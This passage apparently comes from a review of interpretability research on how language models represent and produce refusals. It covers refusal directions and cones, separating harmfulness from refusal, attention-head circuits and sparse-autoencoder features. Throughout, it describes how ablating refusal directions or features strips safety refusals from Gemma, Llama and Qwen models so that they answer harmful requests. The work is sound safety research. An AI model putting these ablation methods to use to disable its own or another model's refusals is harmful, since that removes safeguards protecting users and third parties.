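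Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B is a safety classifier rather than an ordinary chat model. Alibaba trained it to label text as safe or unsafe, so we would expect its activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Without it, the comparison consists of one small Llama model and one mid-sized Qwen model, which differ in family and generation as well as size.

The labels also mark every harmful prompt as refusable, whether or not the model under study would refuse it, so a probe can score well by recognising harmful requests without detecting anything about the decision to refuse. The accuracy of almost 90% after a single layer suggests that the probe is doing this, since at that stage a model has done little more than combine information about individual words.

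Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where intervention will work. Between about a third of the way and halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, every probe was at least 98.5% accurate, so accuracy barely differed between layers. In Qwen2.5-72B, adding the refusal direction at the midpoint had no effect, but adding it three quarters of the way through made the model refuse every harmless prompt. The comparison is only suggestive because the models are different, but a probe may easily tell harmful requests from harmless ones at a layer where a push towards refusal does nothing.

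## Is refusal one direction or several, and does the number grow with size?

A single direction can control refusal even in a model that represents refusal in several ways. Researchers have found many directions that each change refusal, separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and different directions for different reasons to refuse. Larger models may be able to represent more of these directions, but the evidence covers only Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters.

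A toy model shows how changing one direction can control refusal even when several contribute to it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, a and b, and later layers produce a refusal whenever a + b is at least 4. Harmful prompts lie at (3, 3) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Adding 4 to either coordinate makes the model refuse a harmless prompt. Setting either coordinate to zero for a harmful prompt leaves a total of 3, so the model answers.

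Both axes therefore count as refusal directions, even though they are at right angles, and so does every direction between them. Moving along (1, −1) does not affect refusal, because it leaves a + b unchanged. This model has one refusal mechanism that adds two signals, so the number of directions that control refusal is not the number of separate refusal mechanisms.

### Cones of refusal directions

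Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of such directions. They studied Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion. Their concept cone is the set of all directions that result from adding basis vectors with non-negative weights:

cone = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0}

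The basis vectors are at right angles to each other, and n is the cone's dimension. The cone excludes negative weights because moving backwards along a refusal direction lowers refusal. In the toy model, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the a and b axes.

Every direction in a cone should meet two conditions. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely. Ablating it should stop the model refusing harmful prompts without changing its replies to harmless ones.

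Wollschläger and colleagues find these directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting average activations. They start with a random vector and repeatedly adjust it to reduce a measure of error, or loss, while the model's own parameters stay fixed:

loss = w₁ · L(ablation) + w₂ · L(addition) + w₃ · L(retain)

The ablation term is high if the model still refuses harmful prompts without the direction, and the addition term is high if it still answers harmless prompts with the direction added. The retain term is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without ablation. The w's are the terms' weights. To find a cone, the team optimises several vectors together, computing the loss on both the basis vectors and random mixtures of them. After each step, they make the basis vectors perpendicular again.

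They then sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated each one, and had a judge model score the replies to harmful requests. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But the directions in a cone do not all work equally well, and more of them have little effect as the dimension increases.

The toy model suggests why. Suppose it has three coordinates, the same threshold of 4, and harmful prompts at (2, 2, 2). Deleting one coordinate leaves a total of 4, so the model still refuses. Deleting the direction midway between all three leaves 0, so it stops refusing. Deleting directions at the edge of the cone is the first to lose its effect, which Wollschläger and colleagues also observed in real models. A cone's dimension therefore depends on how weak an effect a researcher will accept.

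Some directions within a cone seem to work on prompts where others fail. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions on each prompt and keeping the most effective one suppressed more refusals than ablating one direction and sampling the same number of replies. With many attempts per prompt, random variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

### When two directions are independent

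Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If a layer adds half of coordinate a to the perpendicular coordinate b, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (3, 2.5). If a researcher deletes a before the layer, the activation stays at (0, 1), so b ends at 1 instead of 2.5.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, which is the difference between average activations. Ablating either direction made the other weaker in later layers.

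They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions r and v are independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

Here x is the activation at that layer. Ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other is expressed. To find pairs that meet this condition, the team added a penalty for any change in these similarities over the first 90% of layers.

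Researchers found several directions that were nearly independent of the usual refusal direction and of each other. Each suppressed refusal far more than a random vector did, although each direction's effect weakened as the set grew. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the independent directions together suppressed more refusals with each one added, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the usual direction.

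This is good evidence that the directions carry different information, but weaker evidence that there are several separate decisions to refuse. In the first toy model, different components could write a and b, making them independent until a later layer adds them. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they generated with the usual refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may limit the search to similar mechanisms.

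### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues found that the concept a direction captures depends on which token's activations researchers read. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template that follows it in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate because models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. The team therefore looked at harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a finance question about how to "strangle" options. They checked whether the activation for each of these prompts was closer to the average for refused harmful prompts or the average for answered harmless prompts.

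At the end of the request, exceptions were closer to equally harmful prompts. At the end of the template, they were closer to prompts that drew the same response, although only in later layers in Llama 2. Leaving out the template tokens lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

The usual difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a harmfulness direction when measured at the end of the request. Comparing refused and accepted prompts at the end of the chat template gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

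Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced 94% refusal and the refusal direction 100%, each at its best layer. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

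The test shows that the directions do different things, but what the refusal direction represents is less clear. Subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so it may partly control whether the model writes words of denial or agreement, whatever the question. The team treats the study as proof that harmfulness and refusal can be separated, not as a full account of how models encode them.

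In the earlier size comparisons, Arditi et al. and Armstrong et al. took their directions from template tokens, where refusal dominates in the models Zhao tested. Their results for models of 70 billion parameters or more therefore provide little evidence on whether the representation of harmfulness changes with size.

### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. The eleventh comes from a benchmark for excessive refusal. For each category, they contrasted 32 prompts that should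 not receive a straightforward answer with 32 benign ones.

Cosine similarities between categories in Gemma-2-9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but varied widely:

| Pair of categories | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crime | 0.92 |
| Indeterminate and unsupported requests | 0.80 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
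| Excessive-refusal benchmark and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of at least 0.96, so chance differences between prompts don't explain the low values. Topic alone doesn't explain them either, since every category covered many subjects.

Zhao and colleagues seem to disagree, because they found little difference between refusal directions for different categories. In Qwen2, their refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.89 with those for other kinds of harm, while the average for the harmfulness direction was 0.6. But all their categories involve harm, and many harm-related pairs in Gemma-2-9B also have similarities above 0.8. Most of the lowest similarities in Joad and colleagues' data are between harm-related refusals and other kinds.

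Although the directions differed geometrically, most had similar effects when added. At the strength chosen for Gemma-2-9B, all 11 produced refusal rates of 92% to 100% on harmful prompts and 93% to 100% on benign ones. In Llama and Qwen, every direction except the one for incomplete requests also raised both rates to at least 85%.

Lower strengths are more informative for comparing directions, because the effects can't differ much when a model refuses almost everything. At a strength of 30 in Gemma-2-9B, refusal of benign prompts ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. But two directions can produce nearly the same trade-off at different strengths. The direction for help with crime at 30 and the one for indeterminate requests at 60 both produced 98% refusal of harmful prompts, with 66% and 71% refusal of benign ones, respectively.

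The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made every classified refusal cite the model's limitations as an AI, even when the request was harmful. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often led the model to cite safety (48% and 64% of classified replies, respectively).

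### Shared features and the limits of ablation

To explain the similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Averaging the directions of the top ten features gave a vector that also raised refusal of both harmful and benign prompts. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

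The paper describes a core of features that all categories share, plus others specific to a subject or style of refusal. In Gemma, it took the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category. Any two lists shared 731 to 977 features, depending on the pair and the layer. The paper reports that more than 870 features were common to all 11 lists at each layer, which cannot be right because some pairs shared fewer. Lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, which would inflate the overlap. The steering results are therefore stronger evidence for a shared core than these counts.

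Ablation results are less uniform. Removing a safety-derived direction from Gemma-2-9B eliminated refusals of hate speech, help with crime and inappropriate topics, but between 34% and 45% of refusals remained for the four kinds of request unrelated to safety. Those refusals seem to depend partly on something other than that direction.

Ablating most of the category directions removed few refusals, even though adding them produced many. On a mixed set of prompts that Gemma normally refuses, none of the 11 directions removed more than about 14% of refusals. But a direction from a curated set of 32 harmful prompts removed 76%, while the general safety direction removed only 2%, although the prompts for both came from the same dataset. The choice of prompts can therefore matter as much as the category, so a weak ablation result isn't enough to establish a separate mechanism.

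The paper's summary also overstates one result. It reports that a direction from an even mixture of all 11 categories removed 81% of Gemma's refusals. In the detailed results, that figure comes from a different selection of prompts, and the even mixture averaged only 46% over five samples.

### How many dimensions are needed at once?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions a researcher must change together to reliably produce and suppress a behaviour. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and barely improve it after that. This differs from the dimension of a cone, because a model with a five-dimensional cone can have a steering dimensionality of 1 if each direction in the cone is enough by itself to control refusal.

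The study compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sets of one, two, three and five directions. Safety refusal is the normal response to a harmful request. General refusal occurs when the model is instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions.

For safety refusal, they used the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusal, they paired the same harmless question with a refusing reply and a helpful one, then compared activations at the last token of each reply. They extracted directions from 200 such differences using k-means clustering, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition. They counted a steered reply as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and remained coherent.

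One direction was enough for safety refusal in both models, and further directions added little. All three methods found an effective direction in Qwen, and two did in Llama. For general refusal, ablating even five directions had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The safety refusal directions barely suppressed refusals of harmless questions when the models were instructed to refuse everything.

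General refusal may not need more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues took their directions from the ends of completed replies, so the directions may describe the text of a refusal instead of the earlier decision to follow the instruction. They also ablated only the middle third of the layers by default. Finding the directions another way, or ablating a wider range of layers, might reduce the number of dimensions needed. The results still show that a direction can control safety refusal without controlling every refusal.

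### What the size comparisons show

Much of this evidence cannot isolate the effect of size. Wang and colleagues apply the same protocol to a small and a mid-sized model, but the models come from different families. Zhao and colleagues study only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and say that the effect of size remains unclear. Comparing their results with those from smaller models would mix the effect of size with the effects of different prompts, extraction methods and training.

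Wollschläger and colleagues compare cone dimension across four sizes of Qwen2.5 using the same protocol. At every size, the weakest directions in a cone become much less effective as its dimension increases. This decline is faster in the smaller models, so the larger ones appear to support cones with more dimensions. The difference in performance is gradual, with no clear cut-off for counting the refusal directions in each model.

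One proposed explanation for finding more refusal directions in larger models is their width. The residual stream has 1,536 coordinates in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one, which leaves more room for perpendicular directions that affect refusal. Gradient descent also has more numbers to adjust in the wider model, so it may find more directions that work as interventions even if the model rarely uses them in normal operation.

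The table gives their exact results for single directions: the judge's score on harmful requests after ablation (higher means less refusal) and the points lost on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. "Average" is the usual difference between average activations, and "gradient" is the trained direction.

| Qwen2.5 model | Score, average | Score, gradient | TruthfulQA loss, average | TruthfulQA loss, gradient |
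|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 3B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

A single direction does not become less effective with size here, although the rising scores may partly reflect larger models' ability to write fuller answers. With the usual direction, the TruthfulQA loss is largest at 14 billion parameters, the opposite of the trend Arditi and colleagues found in older models. The loss barely changes with the trained direction, so the larger loss seems to come from how the usual direction was computed rather than from refusal becoming harder to separate from other abilities.

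Joad and colleagues made another comparison within a family, between the original Qwen models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. They tested each model only on prompts it normally refused. The table shows the percentage of these refusals that disappeared after the researchers ablated directions computed from different prompts.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen 1.8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
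| Excessive-refusal benchmark | 76.6 | 91.8 |
| Help with crime | 69.9 | 48.3 |
| Unqualified advice | 34.4 | 8.2 |
| Indeterminate requests | 27.7 | 2.6 |
| Even mixture of 11 categories (average of five samples) | 78.9 | 35.0 |
| Curated harmful prompts | 84.0 | 87.1 |

Ten of the 11 category directions, all but the one for the excessive-refusal benchmark, removed fewer refusals in the larger model than in the smaller one. The best single directions still worked at least as well in the larger model, so controlling refusal did not require more directions. The larger model seems to be more sensitive to which prompts a researcher uses, rather than to represent different kinds of refusal more separately.

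Layer choice may also contribute. The team used layer 14 in both models, a relative depth of 0.58 in the smaller one and 0.44 in the larger. They chose it for the larger model by testing different layers, but one layer may not suit all 11 categories equally well.

None of these four studies tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues say they make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, where they think richer or more redundant circuitry might separate the directions they found. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal with a single direction in three models of that size. One direction can therefore be enough in a large model, but this result doesn't show how many others would also work.

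## Which parts of a model produce a refusal?

Researchers have traced refusal to attention heads in the early and middle layers, to later heads that depend on them, and to hundreds or thousands of sparse features. Removing any single head usually leaves refusal almost intact, but removing one direction from the residual stream can stop it, probably because many components write to that direction. The detailed studies cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, and few of them use the same prompts or methods.

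### Six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat

An early set of experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and 32 simple prompts. Each prompt began "Tell me how to make a", and half then named a harmful object, such as a bomb, while the rest named a harmless one, such as a pie. The researchers measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the last token of the prompt.

Researchers patched activations from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones, one layer and token position at a time. Patching the early layers at the position of the request's object raised the refusal score, but only because it replaced the model's representation of "pie" with that of "bomb". Patching the late layers at the last position changed the output directly.

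Surprisingly, patching a template token after the request in layers 5 to 15 also raised the score. This token has no meaning of its own, so attention must have moved a signal there from the request. When the researchers patched it at layer 9, the model refused, but its reply was still about making a pie.

Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. The researchers patched only the six heads with the largest effects, at that one token. This was enough to push the model towards refusing harmless requests, and doubling the heads' contributions made the refusals explicit. The six heads also wrote in similar directions. Adding the average of those directions to the residual stream caused refusals, and subtracting it suppressed them.

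But when the researchers suppressed the heads on harmful prompts, the model still refused strongly. They concluded that the six heads were sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways could also trigger it. They called their account of the circuit coarse and incomplete, both for this reason and because they had tested mainly one prompt format and one kind of harm, although four of the heads reappeared when they changed the template.

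A toy example shows how a set of heads can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the refusal direction on a harmful prompt, and the model refuses when the total reaches 4. Copying six heads' outputs into a harmless run gives a total of 6, so the model refuses. Suppressing the same six in a harmful run leaves 4, so the model still refuses. Deleting the direction removes the contributions of all ten, so the model no longer refuses.

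### Four steps to a gate head

Frank searched Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B for a gate head and for later heads that depend on it. The analysis combines four methods and uses 120 matched prompt pairs per model in the main runs.

Direct logit attribution comes first because it takes little enough compute to run on every head. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-ranked heads are mostly in the deepest layers. The top head in an initial run on 24 pairs was in the last of the model's 36 layers. A head that late may only pass on a decision that earlier components have made.

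The next method changes what a head writes. Frank takes a direction that separates sensitive prompts from their controls, finds the closest match to it within each head's activation z, and applies

z′ = z − 5(q · z)q

where q is the matching direction, scaled to length 1. A factor of 1 would delete the component along q. A factor of 5 turns a component of 1 into −4, so it reverses the head's signal and makes it four times as strong. This identifies heads with a lot of leverage, but it doesn't measure how much they normally contribute.

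The outcome is the increase in log-probability of the control prompt's continuation, in nats per token. An increase of 1 nat makes each token about 2.7 times as probable on average. The largest effect from a single head was 1.42 nats in Phi-4-mini and 1.02 in Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.14 in Qwen3-8B, where each token became about 1.15 times as probable.

Activation interchange then measures each head's necessity and sufficiency, using only activations that the head really produces. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini, the head that scored highest on this test also scored highest on the directional test. In Qwen3-8B, L22.H7 had the strongest directional effect, but L17.H17 had the best combination of necessity and sufficiency among the ten heads tested.

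L17.H17 has a small effect on refusal, but the effect is consistent across prompts. Because the head's scores are small enough to be noise, Frank tested them by reversing the sign of its effects on randomly chosen prompt pairs. If the head had no consistent effect, these reversals would make little difference to the averages. In 10,000 random reversals, the product of average necessity and average sufficiency never reached the real value.

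Finally, the knockout test shows whether selected later heads depend on the gate. The table gives the results of interchange and knockout.

| Model | Gate candidate | Relative depth | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads suppressed by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 0.50 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 0.41 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 0.47 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |

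All three candidates are in the middle of their models. (Frank lists a depth of 33% for Phi-4-mini, but layer 13 of 32 is 41%.)

The knockout results support the view that later heads depend on the gate, but not that every later head simply amplifies the gate's signal. In each model, one of the tested later heads contributed more after the knockout, with a 95% interval for the change entirely above zero. In Phi-4-mini this was L16.H13, which Frank elsewhere calls the model's top amplifier. This head may compensate for the loss of the gate, or the gate may normally suppress it.

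In a control experiment in Qwen3-8B, the later heads depended more on L17.H17 than on other heads at a similar depth. Over 20 prompt pairs, removing L17.H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing one of ten random heads at a similar depth reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. Frank describes this check as exploratory and reports it only for Qwen3-8B.

The attention patterns in Qwen3-8B also fit the proposed roles. On sensitive prompts, L17.H17 attends mainly to the sensitive word, while on control prompts with the same syntax it attends to punctuation. The later heads attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, as expected if they pass on a signal the gate has already extracted.

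### Why direct attribution misses the gate

Attention head L17.H17 accounts for less than 1% of the direct attribution in Qwen3-8B, but later heads depend on it. Direct attribution excludes the effects a head has through other components.

Suppose a gate writes a vector that directly raises the logits of refusal words by 0.01. Three later heads each raise those logits by 0.5 when they detect this vector. The gate causes a total increase of 1.51, but direct attribution assigns it only 0.01, or about 0.7%, and assigns the rest to the later heads. Setting the gate to zero removes the whole 1.51.

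In the real model, the later heads also receive input from many other components, so removing the gate only weakens them. Each of the later heads that Frank tested in Qwen3-8B also contributes less than 1% directly, so refusal comes from many components that each contribute a little.

Some of those components are MLP blocks, not attention heads. MLP blocks supply about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen3-8B on the varied set of 120 prompt pairs, and about 61% when the prompts concern a single topic. In a separate test that measured changes along a direction inside the model rather than in output words, the top MLP layers had larger effects than the gate. Frank hasn't broken these blocks down into features, so the mapped part of the circuit consists almost entirely of attention heads.

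### Political prompts in Qwen3-8B

Individual heads may matter less in larger models, since necessity falls from 8.45% to 3.37% and 1.13% as size increases across the three models. However, the effect of size can't be separated from differences in model family and prompt subject. The models come from three families, and Frank found the Qwen3-8B circuit on prompts about politically sensitive topics in China, while the work on Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B used harmful requests. Frank also screened nine other models, but without the knockout test.

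Qwen3-8B rarely refused the political prompts. An automated check counted nine refusals in 120, eight about Tiananmen Square and one about Falun Gong. In another run, the automated check also counted nine, but two human raters counted 22 and 44. The model mostly gave factual, slanted or evasive answers to the other prompts. The Qwen3-8B circuit may therefore be a general response to political sensitivity that only sometimes ends in refusal.

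The scoring method adds another complication, because necessity and sufficiency depend on how improbable the control prompt's continuation becomes after the sensitive prompt. One pair matches a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. A sentence about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely answer to the Tiananmen Square question, even for a model that answers both openly.

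Part of the measured gap must therefore come from the difference in topic. The same problem affects harmful requests, because the continuation written for a harmless request rarely fits a harmful one. This may be one reason a single head accounts for only 1 to 8% of the gap. It also means a head could score well because it carries topic information, without playing any special part in refusal.

### What happens to the replies

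Generated replies avoid this problem because they show directly whether the model refuses. Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and generated replies to harmful requests. Two people then labeled 198 of the replies without knowing which intervention had produced each one. They agreed on 194, and a third person settled the other four.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
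|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| L13.H7, the gate candidate | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Ablating the gate hardly changed the replies. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8, but an effect as large as the ten-head group's is very unlikely. The heads that produce refusal in Phi-4-mini seem to be spread over several layers, and when a few are lost, the remaining heads in the same layer or in others can make up for them.

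Changing 26 heads had no more effect than changing ten, so the number of heads is not the only factor. However, no condition changed ten randomly chosen heads, so it isn't clear how much changing any ten heads would reduce refusals. The raters also recorded only whether a reply was a refusal, so some of the non-refusals may be evasions or nonsense.

In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding intervention on all the selected bands of heads reduced the automated count of refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. This is hard to reconcile with the interchange results, in which Gemma-2-2B's gate had by far the highest necessity of the three. A large effect on an internal score evidently does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

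Frank found similar evidence within Phi-4-mini by checking whether interventions that moved the activations further along a mid-layer direction also changed more replies. The correlation was 0.43 across all interventions, but −0.09 after removing the differences between interventions. The second figure is uncertain because most interventions changed almost no replies. The distance the activations moved could distinguish strong interventions from weak ones, but there was no sign that it predicted which prompts the model would stop refusing.

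Frank did not test whether removing heads changes Qwen3-8B's replies, but subtracting enough of the sensitivity direction from the residual stream removed all of the model's refusals of the eight Tiananmen prompts. Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ablated each of the 336 attention heads in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time and found that none was necessary for refusal.

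### From the refusal direction to the output

Cheng and colleagues started from a refusal direction and traced how its effect reaches the output. The table shows the size of the smallest circuit in each model that met their 85% faithfulness threshold.

| Model | Layer steered | Connections needed | Share of all connections considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 900 of 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 13,500 of 124,441 | 11% |
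| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 16,100 of 195,865 | 8% |

The connections outside these circuits reproduced almost none of the effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a random circuit twice as large reproduced less than 10% of it. The circuits contain a similar share of the connections in all three models, but the circuit in Qwen3-8B has about 18 times as many connections as the one in Gemma-2-2B.

Cheng and colleagues trained two other steering vectors for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections. Each vector also worked well through the others' circuits. Several refusal directions in one model can therefore lead to largely the same later computation, which is another reason not to count each direction as a separate mechanism.

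Steering works mostly by changing what attention heads copy and what the MLP blocks compute, and very little by changing which tokens the heads attend to. When the team steered each model while holding the attention weights at their unsteered levels, steering became only 9% less effective on average. Holding the copied values fixed instead made it 64% less effective, and removing the steering vector's direct input to the MLP blocks made it 45% less effective.

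This seems to conflict with the attention patterns of L17.H17, which attends to different tokens in sensitive and control prompts, but the two analyses cover different parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues add their vectors at layer 15 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 in Qwen3-8B, after Frank's gate candidates at layers 13 and 17, respectively. Steering bypasses the step in which the model finds the sensitive word, so the circuits that carry the steering effect cannot include the gates.

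If the studies number heads the same way, they agree on two later heads in Gemma-2-2B, L15.H2 and L16.H1. Frank found that these heads contribute less to refusal when the gate is removed, and they are also among the most important heads in the steering circuit. Cheng and colleagues translated the vectors these heads write during steering into vocabulary words, which included "prohibition" and "forbidding" for L16.H1 and "seriously" and "NEVER" for L15.H2.

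This match is some of the best evidence that particular heads take part in refusal, though neither paper mentions it. The two methods have little in common, and Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so a chance match is unlikely.

### Features that lead to refusal

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can show what kind of content leads a model to refuse. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a search in Gemma-2-2B for layer-5 features that influence the refusal direction at layer 15. It starts with a gradient:

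g = ∂(r̂ · x at layer 15) / ∂(x at layer 5)

score of feature j = g · dⱼ

The gradient g is the small change at layer 5 that would most increase the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15. A feature scores highly if its direction dⱼ points the same way as g. The researchers added up each feature's scores over all the tokens in a prompt.

They applied this to three innocent requests that they had written to be close to the border of refusal. Gemma-2-2B normally answers all three. The researchers then added high-scoring features to the prompt's activations, one at a time:

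| Request | Feature added | Reason given for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging someone | Sexual content | Sexually explicit material |
| A lab experiment with a new bacterium | Infectious disease | A potentially dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam | Scams are illegal and harmful |

The added feature seems to change how the model interprets the request, which then leads it to refuse. Adding the refusal direction itself also made the model refuse, but with different wording. For the hugging request, that refusal was about consent and cultural differences. Features with strongly negative scores represented innocent interpretations of a hug, such as a greeting or a farewell.

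This is good evidence that many kinds of content can contribute to one refusal direction. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because the researchers tested only three prompts and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They also added features only to prompts that the model would otherwise answer, which shows that the features can cause a refusal but not that the model's ordinary refusals depend on them.

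### Redundant features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, tested which features refusal depends on by ablating features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 861 harmful prompts. They selected the features in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, adding more until ablating them produced a harmful reply. They then discarded blocks of five features that had little effect on the probability of the refusal opener "I".

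| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features kept, over all prompts | 2,538 | 110 |
| Prompts on which ablation succeeded | 33% | 70% |
| Kept features that were inactive on prompts they affected | 1,656 | 77 |
| Successful prompts without the inactive features | 103 | 372 |

The feature counts don't show that refusal is simpler in the larger model. The team considered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B but only ten in Llama-3.1-8B, because ablating more produced degenerate replies. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the search could have found at most 320 features, however many are involved in refusal.

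The features matter for refusal. When the team instead ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features, they got no harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B and only five from Gemma-2-2B. It is less clear what the original features represent. Some concern harm and violence, but most have automatic descriptions that mention punctuation or programming. The team also labelled features by the kinds of harmful prompt that activated them, but human annotators agreed with these labels only 13% of the time.

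Ablation succeeded on far fewer prompts when Prakash and colleagues left out the inactive features, even though ablating a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. Successes fell from about 600 prompts to 372 in Llama-3.1-8B and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, because some of the inactive features switch on when the active ones are ablated and preserve the refusal. Both groups therefore have to be removed.

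That would explain why removing individual components so often fails, but the Llama-3.1-8B results complicate this explanation. About 74% of the inactive features became active on the template's tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every input. That marker has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activation cannot contain any information about the request.

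These features therefore cannot be backup detectors that switch on in response to harm. More likely, the ablation changes the opening marker's activation, and attention carries that change to later tokens. The features could still shift the model's general tendency to refuse.

Results in Gemma-2-2B support the original explanation better. The inactive features switched on at many different tokens, and only 16% of their activity was at the opening marker. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features to high values at the opening marker, the model described meditation as harmful, and at even higher values it refused to discuss it. The same intervention in Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text that repeated "no", but no clear refusals.

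The team also used a statistical model of how features interact to find more features related to the ones they had kept. Ablating only these new features succeeded on 330 of 372 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, but on only eight in Gemma-2-2B. The team suggests that refusal is more diffuse in Gemma-2-2B, the smaller model. However, they searched the two models so differently that the search methods could explain the gap. The feature sets are also specific to the SAEs used. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

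### Where the results agree and conflict

Removing small sets of heads did not stop refusal in the models where researchers checked the replies afterward. They removed the six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, the gate and single-layer groups in Phi-4-mini, the head bands in Gemma-2-2B, and each head individually in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This result fits the toy model in which many heads add to one total, and it explains how a refusal direction can be easy to remove when the components that write it are not.

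The results for Gemma-2-2B suggest a possible route through the model. Features at layer 5 represent dangerous interpretations of a request, L13.H2 starts the refusal computation, the refusal direction is strong by layer 15, and L15.H2 and L16.H1 push the output towards words of prohibition. But this route combines results from separate experiments that used different prompts, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The model still refused 29 times out of 30 after the head-band intervention, which suggests that either there are other routes or the intervention was too weak to block this one.

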